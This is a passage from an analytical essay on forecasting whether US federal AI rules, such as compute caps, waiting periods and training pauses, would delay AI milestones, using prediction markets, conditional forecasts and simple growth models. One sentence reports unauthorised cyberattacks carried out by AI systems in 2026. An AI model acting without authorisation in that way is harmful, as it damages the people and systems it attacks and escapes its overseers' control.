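The panel's overall accuracy depends on how one scores that question. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If the reporting rule counts as a yes because it existed before 2026, the three forecasts score 0.25, the same as answering 50 percent to every question. If it counts as a no because Trump had revoked it by then, they score 0.02, close to a perfect 0. People who write policy questions should therefore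 specify whether the rule must still be in force on the deadline or only have existed at some point before it.

The workshop panel also put the chance of compute limits by 2025 at 10 percent without a moderate AI catastrophe and 30 percent if one came first. A moderate catastrophe was loosely defined as a disaster that led a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The unauthorised cyberattacks that AI systems carried out in 2026 may meet this definition, and Congress has not limited compute. Concern over Mythos did lead to the voluntary order and the export directive within about two months, so the executive branch has responded to alarm faster than Congress has.

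Anyone repeating the exercise could borrow wording from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which asked whether Congress would substantively regulate AI before 2026. To count, a bill had to name AI explicitly, create binding requirements such as mandatory safety standards, and become law by signature or veto override. That wording excludes speeches, voluntary programmes, bills that pass only one chamber, and executive orders, which would need a separate question.

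### Prices on prediction markets

Prediction markets provide probabilities that update daily, but these may be for a different event from the one in the model. On the betting exchange Kalshi, a contract on AI regulation becoming law by January 1, 2027 stood at 32 percent in March 2026. The terms, reproduced in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, cover laws that forbid products built on language models, restrict the training of those models, prevent certain uses or limit sales of such products abroad. A law against using chatbots for one kind of customer service could therefore settle the contract at yes without delaying any milestone, while a law that required only audits would not seem to qualify.

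A similar contract on Polymarket, another exchange, traded at 30 cents in mid-May, implying a 30 percent chance. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows only $1,900 of liquidity then and no trades in the previous day, so one modest bet could have moved the price by several points. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* reports that 597 traders had exchanged about $96,000 by June, which is still little money for such a major question.

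Both contracts are about to expire, so a forecaster who wants to use their prices has to convert them into a yearly rate:

yearly rate = −ln(1 − price) ÷ years remaining

In mid-May about 0.64 years remained, so a price of 30 percent implies a rate of 0.56 a year, more than three times the estimate from Laplace's rule. At that rate, the chance of a law in the last 26 days of 2026 is about 4 percent, so the contract should have lost most of its value by early December even if traders' views of Congress had not changed.

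The equivalent contracts for 2025 ended without a qualifying law. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* lists one contract at 1 cent that December and notes that the Take It Down Act did not count. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* reports that Polymarket's version resolved to no. One year is not enough to show that traders systematically overestimate the chance of Congress passing such a law. But 2026 will probably also end without one, so a rate of 0.56 looks too high for laws that would affect frontier research.

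Markets on federal preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws, need even more care. Manifold's play-money market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 24 percent in March. A law that penalises states for regulating AI could satisfy the market's criteria without placing a duty on any developer. That outcome falls under "no binding rule", and it would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

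Election market prices are less ambiguous because everyone agrees on who won. But they only give the probability of each winner. A forecaster also needs the probability of each rule being adopted under each winner, which no election market can provide.

### Adoption and repeal as yearly rates

A single weight such as "15 percent for testing duties" is incomplete without a period. Federal rules have more time to appear before a distant milestone than before a near one, so it is better to estimate a yearly rate and let the model work out the weight for each arrival date. If a rule has a constant adoption rate of 15 percent a year, the chance that the government adopts it within t years is

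1 − e^(−0.15t)

A rate of 15 percent gives a 14 percent chance for a milestone one year away and a 53 percent chance for one five years away. This rate is illustrative, though it lies between the two estimates from Laplace's rule. A rate of 5 percent would give chances of 5 and 22 percent, and a rate of 30 percent would give 26 and 78 percent.

Governments also repeal rules. Let p be the chance that the rule is in force, a the adoption rate and r the repeal rate. Adoption can happen only while no rule exists and repeal only while one does, so

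dp/dt = a(1 − p) − rp

Starting with no rule, the solution is

p(t) = [a ÷ (a + r)] × (1 − e^(−(a + r)t))

At a repeal rate of 25 percent a year, a rule lasts four years on average, the length of a presidential term. With a = 0.15 and r = 0.25, the chance that the rule is in force is 12 percent after one year and 32 percent after five.

| Years to milestone | Adopted at some point | In force at the milestone | Average time in force before it |
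|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 12% | 0.8 months |
| 2 | 26% | 21% | 2.8 months |
| 3 | 36% | 26% | 5.6 months |
| 5 | 53% | 32% | 13 months |
| 10 | 78% | 37% | 34 months |

The last column averages over all futures, including those in which the rule never exists. This average matters because most rules delay a milestone only while they are in force. Moving the milestone from one year away to five raises the chance that the rule is in force when the milestone is reached by a factor of less than 3, but gives the rule about 16 times as long to have an effect. A forecaster who applied a full year's delay to 12 percent of near-term futures would overstate the effect, because in most of those futures the rule would have taken effect only a few months before the milestone.

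Under the formula, the government can readopt a rule it has repealed. If repeal were always final, the chance that the rule is in force after five years would be 28 percent instead of 32. Laws also take time to take effect. OpenAI's proposal would make evaluations mandatory only after CAISI had enough staff and expertise to carry them out. If a rule needs a year between adoption and enforcement, it cannot affect a milestone one year away. For a milestone five years away, the delay lowers the chance that the rule takes effect in time from 53 to 45 percent, ignoring repeal.

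### From rates to a full set of weights

These rates give the chance that some federal rule is in force, but the model needs a weight for each scenario. Five probabilities estimated separately often don't add up to 100 percent. It is easier to ask how likely any binding rule is, then how likely that rule is to include at least release control, and so on up to a pause.

In the example below, the chance of any binding rule comes from the adoption-and-repeal formula, and the other inputs are invented. A binding rule in force has a 40 percent chance of going as far as release control. A rule that goes that far has a 50 percent chance of also limiting research, and a rule that limits research has a 30 percent chance of amounting to a pause.

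| Scenario | Milestone in 1 year | Milestone in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| No binding rule | 88% | 68% |
| Testing duties | 7% | 19% |
| Release control | 2% | 6% |
| Research limits | 2% | 5% |
| Pause | 1% | 2% |

Under this method, the government can adopt strong rules without first adopting weak ones. Leicht expects that if the speed of progress alarms politicians before anyone has designed a workable way to slow it, they will resort to blunt measures such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models. Someone who finds that convincing should raise the later percentages, since a rule adopted in a crisis is more likely to be severe, but might not need to change the chance of any rule.

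### Election timing

A constant rate is convenient but doesn't capture how federal policy tends to change after elections. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his new term. An executive order issued in 2027 could be revoked the same way on January 20, 2029, while a statute would stay in force until Congress repealed it, either with the president's agreement or by overriding a veto. Because a statute is harder to repeal, a model could lower its repeal rate from 25 to 10 percent, which raises its chance of being in force after five years from 32 to 43 percent.

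Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, before the next administration takes office in January 2029. Anyone who shares this view can ignore the 2028 presidential election when setting weights for that milestone. The weights should depend on what Trump will sign or order, and on whether a crisis could bring enough Republicans to join the Democrats.

For later milestones, the 2028 election can matter more than anything in the current record. Suppose the adoption rate is 8 percent a year under the present administration from January 2027 to January 2029, then becomes 30 percent under a president who favours regulation or 5 percent under one who opposes it, and the two are equally likely to win. Ignoring repeal, the chance of adoption is 8 percent by the end of 2027 and 46 percent by January 2032. Knowing who won the election would change the later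 figure to 65 percent if the winner favours regulation, or 27 percent if the winner opposes it.

Several administrations may hold office before a milestone in the 2030s, and each can undo what the last one did. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their median for artificial general intelligence, and six presidential elections will take place before then. Over that long, the probability that a rule is in force approaches a ÷ (a + r), or 37.5 percent with the original rates, whether or not the rule exists today. A forecaster with a 2050 median should therefore spend little effort predicting what the present Congress will do and more estimating how long federal technology rules usually last.

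## Asking forecasters and markets what would happen under a policy

Scenario weights are of little use without a milestone date for each scenario. A modeller can get those dates by simulation or by asking people for conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated policy or event occurs. Few published conditional forecasts concern US policy and AI milestones. Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread, because the difference between the forecast dates with and without a rule usually isn't the delay the rule would cause.

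### Paired questions

A paired question asks for the same forecast twice, once assuming that an event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. When the answer is known, the forecasting site scores the forecast whose assumption came true and annuls the other.

Twelve forecasters on Metaculus answered a pair of conditional questions, one assuming the US would restrict compute before 2026 and the other assuming it would not. They expected AI capable of developing AI software to arrive 15 months later with the restriction than without it. Another Metaculus pair, with 15 forecasters, was about restraint by three AI companies. In a third, an AI milestone is the condition and a US rule is the outcome.

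| Condition | Forecast | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| US restricts compute before 2026 | Date of AI that can develop AI software | July 2028 | April 2027 |
| Three AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026 | Date of artificial general intelligence | May 2030 | April 2028 |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | US restricts compute before 2050 | 30% | 15% |

Neither kind of restraint came about by the deadline, so Metaculus annulled both "yes" dates, and nobody can check them. By July 2026, about 1,900 people had answered Metaculus's unconditional question about when general AI will arrive, but the samples for the conditional questions are tiny.

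Nobody seems to have paired a US election with an AI milestone on Metaculus or Manifold. The nearest questions pair an election with AI policy. In Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting …* (2025), 106 forecasters gave federal reporting requirements a 15 percent chance of lasting until the end of 2025. Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase …* (2024) stood at 30 percent with 13 traders. Both cover only a Trump victory, so they don't allow a comparison between candidates. Conditional questions are a well-established format. *Metaculus launches Conditional Cup*, for example, announced a tournament with a new pair every week.

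### Markets that cancel bets

In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on the same kind of question. A contract might pay $1 if a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives before 2029, on condition that Congress enacts a compute cap by the end of 2027. If Congress enacts no cap by then, a trader who bought the contract for 40 cents gets the 40 cents back. If Congress does enact one, the trader receives $1 if SAR arrives before 2029 and nothing otherwise. Because traders win or lose money only if Congress enacts the cap, the price estimates the probability that SAR arrives before 2029 given a cap.

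Another design avoids refunds. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, split a dollar into four shares, one for each combination of a decision and an outcome. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) recommends the same structure. Applied to a rule and a milestone, it gives

P(milestone given rule) = price of "rule and milestone" ÷ price of "rule"

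If a contract on both the rule and the outcome trades at 10 cents, and a contract on the rule alone trades at 25 cents, the probability of the outcome given the rule is 10/25, or 40 percent. This division magnifies small pricing errors when the rule is unlikely. If the contract on the rule trades at 0.6 cents, an error of 0.1 cents in the price of the joint contract changes the conditional probability by 17 percentage points.

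### Conditional trees

Pairs and markets both require someone to choose the conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees to find conditions worth asking about. An interviewer starts with a distant "ultimate question" and asks an expert which nearer events would most change the answer. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of AI-caused human extinction by 2100.

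The researchers scored each question by the average share of uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove. The highest-scoring question, about an ineffective response to large-scale deaths caused by AI, scored 6.34 percent. A question about compute restrictions, taken from an existing forecasting site, scored 0.13 percent.

That low score partly reflects how unlikely compute restrictions are, so it doesn't mean they would achieve little. For example, a rule might cut a forecaster's estimate of some risk from 10 percent to 5. If the rule has a 50 percent chance of being adopted, learning whether it is adopted moves the estimate by 2.5 percentage points on average. If it has a 2 percent chance, the average movement is only about 0.2 points.

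If the ultimate question is the date of an AI milestone, the method could show which policy events a timeline forecaster should watch. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) shows how to publish the results, with one ultimate question, four indicators and four conditional pairs that link them. But the interviews are expensive, and forecasters made some of the study's forecasts in a minute or less. McCaslin and colleagues also didn't require the links in a tree to be causal, so a tree can show that a rule helps predict the outcome without showing that it affects the outcome.

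### Why the gap isn't the delay

Congress is more likely to restrict AI if AI is advancing fast, so news that a restriction has passed is evidence of fast progress. Forecasters who account for this will predict earlier dates.

Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without a rule, the milestone is 2 years away if progress is fast and 10 years away if it is slow. A rule has a 40 percent chance of passing if progress is fast and a 10 percent chance if it is slow, and it delays the milestone by one year in either case.

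| | Rule passes | Rule doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fast world | 20% of futures, 3 years | 30% of futures, 2 years |
| Slow world | 5% of futures, 11 years | 45% of futures, 10 years |
| Average time to milestone | 4.6 years | 6.8 years |

The rule passes in 25 percent of futures, and 80 percent of those are fast worlds. The expected time if it passes is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 11 = 4.6 years. Fast worlds make up 40 percent of the remaining futures, so the expected time without the rule is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 years. A rule that delays AI by a year therefore appears to speed it up by 2.2 years, even though every forecaster has reasoned correctly.

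The rule delays the milestone by 1 year, but it appears to speed it up because futures with the rule include a larger share of fast worlds, which lowers the average time to the milestone by 3.2 years. Even a rule that caused a three-year delay would appear to speed it up slightly. Forecasting sites usually report medians, which make the distortion worse here, since the median is 3 years with the rule and 10 without it.

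The conditional dates are still the right ones to average in an all-in forecast. Weighting 4.6 years at 25 percent and 6.8 years at 75 percent gives the correct 6.25 years. But it would be a mistake to treat 6.8 years as the no-slowdown date and add the rule's delay to it, because the expected time would be 6 years if nobody could ever pass the rule.

In the Metaculus pair about compute restrictions before 2050, forecasters thought restrictions twice as likely if AI matched human intelligence by 2040 than if it didn't, which suggests that they expect fast progress and regulation to go together. If the rule in the example passed in 30 percent of fast worlds and 15 percent of slow ones, the expected times would be 5.7 years with it and 6.4 years without it, so the rule would still appear to speed AI up.

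The bias can also go the other way and exaggerate a restriction's effect. A country that restricts compute may be one where voters distrust AI and towns refuse new data centres. Those things would also slow AI, so attributing the whole delay to the restriction would be a mistake. In the pair about restricting compute before 2026, the date was later with the restriction. That could reflect the restriction itself or a wider hostility to AI. The 12 forecasters may also have ignored the wording and estimated what a restriction would cause. The two dates don't show which explanation is right.

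### The dispute over conditional markets

The same problem matters to people who want to govern by conditional markets. Under the system Hanson calls futarchy, a government would run one market on how things will go if it adopts a policy and another on how they will go if it doesn't, then choose the option with the better forecast.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), and again in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025), that conditional markets have the same weaknesses as observational studies. A conditional market estimates the probability of A after learning that B has happened, written P(A|B). Someone deciding whether to do B needs the probability of A if they bring B about, written P(A|do(B)). For example, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but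 they are also richer and healthier in other ways, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin does little.

Dynomight also argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B always lands the same way, with a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. A contract on each coin pays $1 if that coin lands heads. After trading ends, the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other.

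If traders expect to learn the truth about coin B before trading ends, buying it early carries almost no risk. They win if it always lands heads and get their money back if it always lands tails. Its price should therefore approach $1, even though coin A is the better choice given what anyone knows at the start. Even if the organiser flipped the wrong coin one time in ten, a contract on B would be worth 93 cents.

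Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, then ran the experiment with real traders. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders soon bid coin B far above coin A, as predicted.

Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't fix this as long as the market refunds bets when the final price is too low. A trader's profit doesn't depend on what would have happened in the cases where bets are refunded. Two traders who disagree only about those cases should therefore bid the same amount, and nobody can tell from the price which of them is right.

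In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both the coin experiment and a variant with a random closing time produce badly biased prices. He had discussed the problem since 1999 as "decision selection bias". It occurs only when the decision-maker uses information that arrived after traders set the price. Organisers can avoid it by letting insiders trade and announcing exactly when the decision will happen. If the timing is uncertain, they can hold a market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also argues that the bias is rarely large enough to reverse the ranking of two options.

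Dynomight and Hanson never quite settled the point. In the comments on the June post, Dynomight asked whether Hanson believed that prices in general converge on the causal probability. Hanson answered that they converge on whichever conditional estimate is most profitable, and that decision-makers should use that estimate.

A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias appears even when the market decides the policy and no outside information arrives. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would slightly harm the economy, but traders might believe that a market would approve such a luxury only if most of them privately thought the economy was strong. Contracts conditional on approval would then trade higher, and the market would approve the statue. A useful bailout could fail because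 its approval would suggest that a crisis was coming. A pause on AI development resembles the bailout, since adopting one would suggest that AI had become dangerous.

The essay's field evidence is weaker than its theory. Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like car features, conditional on Ford testing them. Traders were much too optimistic about features with low prices, perhaps because they assumed that Ford would test only promising ones. But Ford may also have unwound some of those bets, in which case the study of the markets wrongly counted them as failures.

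The disagreement matters less than it seems for forecasts about federal AI rules. Congress doesn't let markets decide, and it would vote on a compute cap months or years after today's traders set their prices, with much more evidence about AI. Hanson warns against this sequence, so both sides should expect a biased price.

### Getting closer to the effect of a rule

The most practical remedy is to hold technical progress constant. A forecaster would first ask how advanced AI will be on the day of the decision, then ask for the milestone date with and without the rule at each level of progress. In the worked example, the two dates are exactly one year apart in both the fast and slow worlds.

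This requires four dates instead of two and makes each condition less likely. The slow world with the rule has only a 5 percent chance of occurring, so a market conditional on it would refund its traders 19 times out of 20. The organiser also needs a public measure of progress, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, read before the rule has had time to affect it. Some bias would remain if Congress acted on something the index missed, for instance a classified briefing about an unreleased model.

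Forecasts conditional on different election winners can differ even if the winner has no effect on the outcome being forecast. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the blogger Anders_H, gives an example involving a presidential election. With AI, a disaster might push voters towards a candidate who favours regulation and also reveal how capable AI has become. Forecasters could reduce this problem by comparing a narrow win for one candidate with a narrow win for the other. When a few thousand votes decide an election, the result is closer to random and gives much less evidence about the state of AI.

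That comparison measures the effect of a president, and estimating the effect of a rule takes another step. If a rule would delay the milestone by one year, and one candidate would adopt it with 45 percent probability and the other with 15 percent, the forecasts for the two candidates should differ by only 0.3 years. Dividing by 0.3, the difference in probabilities, recovers the one-year delay, but it also turns a two-month error in the gap between forecasts into an error of nearly seven months. The division is valid only if the president affects the milestone through that rule alone. This assumption is hard to defend because presidents also set chip export policy and influence permits for power plants.

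In principle, randomisation would remove the bias entirely. Hanson suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject 5 percent of the policies it would otherwise have adopted. One reader replied that the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection, and the worked example supports this. Random rejections barely change the estimates from the ordinary pair of markets, which become 4.6 years with the rule and 6.75 years without it. A market that counted only randomly rejected rules would give 3.6 years, exactly one year less than the estimate with the rule, but it would settle in only 1.25 percent of futures.

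Traders have little reason to take part in a market that settles so rarely. *No, Futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* defends randomisation by scaling up the stakes, so that a market that settles one time in a thousand offers a thousand times the money. *Futarchy is parasitic* argues that this invites manipulation if officials follow the price when the market doesn't settle. A company bidding for a government contract would risk its money only when the market settled, but would gain whenever officials trusted the price. If 1 percent of markets settled and officials followed the price 80 percent of the time, the company could profitably commit about 160 times the value of the contract. An AI company facing a costly rule would have a similar incentive. Congress is also very unlikely to let a lottery cancel a law it has just passed.

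A forecaster can also ask about the effect directly, for example: "Suppose a compute cap takes effect on March 1, 2027, for reasons unrelated to how fast AI is advancing. When will SAR arrive? When will it arrive if there is no cap?" Someone who accepts the premise will give the same chance of a fast world in both answers. In the worked example, the answers would be 7 years with the cap and 6 years without it.

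At most one of those answers can be checked against a real outcome, and even that one assumes a cap imposed for no reason. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* discusses reciprocal scoring, which rewards top forecasters for predicting one another's judgments. This gives them a reason to think carefully about a question with no observable answer, but it can't penalise a mistake they all share.

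Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, considers such counterfactual forecasts more relevant to decisions than conditional ones in principle, but warns that they depend heavily on the details of the regulation. A respondent who imagines a cap with generous exemptions will give a different date from one who imagines a strict cap. Careful drafting does not fully prevent such differences in interpretation. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple. Although the organisers worked with experts on the definition, some participants seem to have understood it differently.

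Direct questions are nonetheless the best choice for most timeline work, because the other methods depend on rare events or on governments that agree to act at random. Forecasters should give their reasons as well as their dates, so that a modeller can check which version of the rule each had in mind.

### Wording the question

All of these methods need a precise condition, and "Congress regulates AI" is too vague. While Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) was trading, its creator had to decide whether a watered-down moratorium on state laws would count, and ruled that it would if the penalty was so severe that no state would realistically regulate. Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation be in …* allowed for a court ruling or for executive action that cut funding to states. Another Manifold market,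 on an international moratorium, required the restriction to be binding or enforced.

A condition can also be met for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Manifold's version of the question about US compute restrictions, such limits might arise from concerns about cryptocurrency or the environment. A law against large cryptocurrency mines might meet the condition but barely affect an AI company. For a timeline forecast, the condition should state what a frontier developer may no longer do, such as spend more than a certain share of its compute on improving capabilities.

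Timing causes a less obvious error. A condition such as "the rule passes before 2050" includes futures in which the rule passes after the milestone and so can't delay it. Requiring the rule to take effect before the milestone excludes those futures but introduces a new bias, because a late milestone leaves more time for a rule to pass.

A rule with no effect can appear to delay AI by about four years. At the 15 percent yearly adoption rate used earlier for scenario weights, such a rule has a 26 percent chance of passing within 2 years and a 78 percent chance within 10. If the milestone is equally likely to be 2 or 10 years away, the expected time to it is 8.0 years when the rule passes first and 3.9 years when it doesn't.

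A fixed date solves this. The question can ask how many more months the milestone will take if the rule is in force on January 1, 2028, and how many if it isn't, assuming in both cases that the milestone hasn't happened by then. Abaluck's template for conditional questions adds other details to settle in advance, including the threshold for the outcome, the deadline and which countries count.

Even a well-worded market fails if hardly anyone trades in it. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave the US compute restriction a 0.6 percent chance of happening before 2026. At those odds, a trader who knew that a contract conditional on the restriction was underpriced by 20 cents could expect to earn 0.12 cents per contract, with the money tied up until the refund. If the condition were an election result with even odds, the trader could expect to earn 10 cents. *Mantic Monday*, a column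 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested in January 2026 that Polymarket and Kalshi may lack the right questions, since many of the questions behind important disagreements are long-term, conditional or hard to resolve.

People still cite thin markets. In the discussion of *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets*, a Manifold newsletter writer admitted it had been "sloppy" to use a conditional market as evidence that Gretchen Whitmer was a reasonable running mate for Kamala Harris.

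Prices for unlikely policies can mislead even when traders are careful. A commenter on Dynomight's post imagined a market on cancer treatments, one of which is to amputate the left leg. The treatment is right for about 1 percent of patients, and tests will show which ones. Traders can safely bid up its price because they will get their money back unless the tests favour amputation. Similarly, the price in a market on an emergency pause in AI development would reflect the kind of crisis in which Congress might adopt a pause, so it would be of little use for predicting the effects of a pause imposed next month.

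## Translating a rule into the inputs of a model

Simulation avoids the bias in conditional questions, because a modeller can run the same simulated history with and without a rule. But no timeline model takes the Great American AI Act as an input, so the modeller has to decide which inputs the act would change, by how much and from what date.

Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a rule can slow AI only by reducing an input to AI development, such as training compute, experiment compute or labour, or by making companies use their inputs less efficiently. For example, a ban on neuralese, in which an AI reasons in numbers that people can't read instead of in words, would reduce efficiency. If a rule does neither, the modeller should enter a delay of zero, however strict the rule seems.

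Safeguard requirements can increase the compute needed for a given result, because safer algorithms may be less efficient. They can also force a company to stop training until it has installed the safeguards. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even proposals centred on safeguards depend on limiting inputs.

A simple equation helps to keep the inputs apart. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between an Automated Coder (AC) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as

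rate of progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here F is the capability of the company's best model and φ(F) is the productivity of research that uses that model. K is the company's total compute, and x is the share it uses to improve capabilities. The exponent ε measures how strongly progress responds to compute. Gan sets it to 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, and compute doubles every six months. With these values, the equation is useful for seeing how a rule works, but its results are not independent evidence about dates.

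### Which input each rule changes

| Rule | Direct change in the model | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Less compute for training, experiments and AI agents | Growth in total compute, work by human researchers |
| Waiting period | Research uses an older model | Training and experiments |
| Training pause | No new frontier models | Experiments and algorithmic progress |
| Release ban | None | All research inside the company |
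| Disclosure and testing duties | Less staff time for research | Nearly everything |

A compute cap lowers x in Gan's equation. In a more detailed model it lowers several inputs, because Larsen and Dean's definition of capabilities research includes experiments, data generation, training and the AI agents that help with them. A modeller who reduces only training compute will underestimate the delay.

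*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under this formula, if a cap reduces research compute from 64 to 15 percent of the total and labour stays the same, software progress falls to 52 percent of its previous speed. If AI agents do all the work and the cap cuts their compute by the same proportion, software progress falls to 23 percent. The result for a real company would depend on how much of the work people still did.

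A waiting period leaves x unchanged and replaces φ(F) with the productivity of research that uses an older model. Gan assumes that a TED-AI makes research ten times as fast as an AC does. If the frontier moves a tenth of the way from AC to TED-AI during the waiting period, research runs 21 percent slower than it would with the newest model. If the frontier moves halfway, research runs 68 percent slower. A wait of the same length therefore slows research more when AI progress is faster. Gould and Bostock say that a short wait has a modest effect because researchers keep using a model that is only slightly behind. A forecaster who doubts that AI will speed up research much should also expect little delay from a waiting period.

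The effective length of the wait depends on when it starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), proposes starting it when a developer registers a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, with an auditor, and letting the developer keep training in the meantime. One variant would start the wait from any earlier checkpoint that was sufficiently similar to the final one. If a company registered such a checkpoint 30 days before training ended, a 60-day wait would delay the finished model by only 30 days, so the delay to enter in the timeline model would be 30 days.

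A freeze is stricter than a waiting period. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines it as a ban on using any model above a fixed capability level in AI research. Under a freeze, φ in Gan's equation stops rising while compute continues to grow. elifland and romeo expect a compute cap to slow progress immediately and a deployment lag or freeze to have more of its effect later.

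A training pause stops companies from producing better models, but they can keep looking for better algorithms. Suppose that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and compute grows 2.5-fold. After a six-month pause, a company can train with algorithms 1.7 times as efficient and 1.6 times as much compute, which together give 2.7 times the effective compute of the run it postponed. The company mainly loses six months of help from the model it didn't train. Lifland calls the accumulated improvements a "software overhang" and warns that they could cause a burst of progress when training resumes. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks has a simulated effect of only two or three days.

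A model that doesn't simulate training runs would wrongly show capability rising throughout a training pause.

A pause can also cover experiments. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their compute for serving customers, which sets x to zero. It still expects people to find ways to run existing models with less compute, so software efficiency should keep improving somewhat.

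A ban on releasing a model leaves every term in Gan's equation unchanged, and it could speed up research if the company redirects compute it had reserved for customers. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers and 64 percent for capabilities research. Moving all of the customer compute to research would raise research compute by 30 percent. A release ban slows progress indirectly and later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists ways in which AI progress feeds further progress, including revenue, investment, access to talent and data from users. A long ban would weaken some of these, and a modeller could represent that as slower growth in K.

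Blocking powers need a separate input for each activity the government can block. Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to stop commercial releases, internal training and internal use. Stopping a release has no direct effect on research, but stopping internal use works like a waiting period, and stopping training works like a training pause.

Disclosure duties mostly take staff time. Under the detailed version of the compute-disclosure plan, by Dean and Larsen (2026), a company would log its computing jobs, sort them into categories and perhaps publish the totals every two weeks. If this took 2 percent of all research labour, Tadepalli's formula would make software progress 1.1 percent slower, a delay of about eight days over two years. Gan's equation has no term for staff, so it can't represent this effect. *AI Takeoff* (2026), by the forum user ronbodkin, models researchers as dividing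 their time between implementation, judging experiments and overseeing AI agents, so legal duties can be added as extra work for them. That extra work would matter more if human judgment limits the pace of research. Testing duties can also cause a longer delay if the company must finish the tests before using a model internally, and the modeller should then include a waiting period.

Some rules apply only under certain conditions. A 10 percent compute cap throughout takeoff is unconditional, but a limit that applies only to models with inadequate safeguards requires the modeller to simulate the safeguards too. A modeller also can't represent a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe as a fixed reduction in compute, because the delay it causes depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's model, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if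 it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

### One-off cuts and slower growth

A rule can reduce the amount of an input once or reduce the rate at which it grows. To see what a one-off cut does, take Larsen and Dean's example company and cap its capabilities research at 15 percent of compute. The cut from 64 percent is 4.3-fold. If the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, research compute returns to its old level after

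ln 4.3 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.6 years

The company keeps the models it has already trained, so its capability doesn't fall. But from then on, its research compute is 1.6 years behind where it would have been without the cap.

The length of the setback depends on the growth rate and the starting share. The setback is 1.4 years if compute grows 2.8-fold a year, as in ronbodkin's model, and just over one year at Gan's fourfold growth. The starting share of 64 percent is also illustrative rather than measured. Gan assumes that companies use 50 percent for capabilities research, which would reduce the setback to 1.3 years at 2.5-fold growth.

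A rule that slows growth has a cumulative effect. If it halves the growth rate, compute takes two years instead of one to grow 2.5-fold, so it grows about 1.6-fold a year. The table shows the delay in reaching a given level of compute.

| Time to reach the level without the rule | Delay from a 4.3-fold cut | Delay from halving the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 2 years |
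| 5 years | 1.6 years | 5 years |
| 10 years | 1.6 years | 10 years |

The one-off cut delays a near milestone more than slower growth does, but slower growth causes a much longer delay for a milestone in the 2030s. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the same reasoning to capability, using a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

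How Congress words a cap on research compute determines whether the cap reduces that compute once or slows its growth. A fixed percentage of a company's total compute is a one-off cut, because the permitted amount grows with the total. If the permitted percentage halved every year, research compute would grow only 1.25-fold a year. An absolute limit on the number of operations would stop that growth, so effective compute would rise only through better algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a level of effective compute that was two years away would then be 3.7 years away.

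### From lost compute to a later milestone

A 1.6-year setback in research compute may delay a milestone by less than 1.6 years, because part of the progress comes from algorithms, which researchers would keep improving under a cap. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and compute grows 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold. At that rate, making up for a 4.3-fold cut in training compute takes about nine months.

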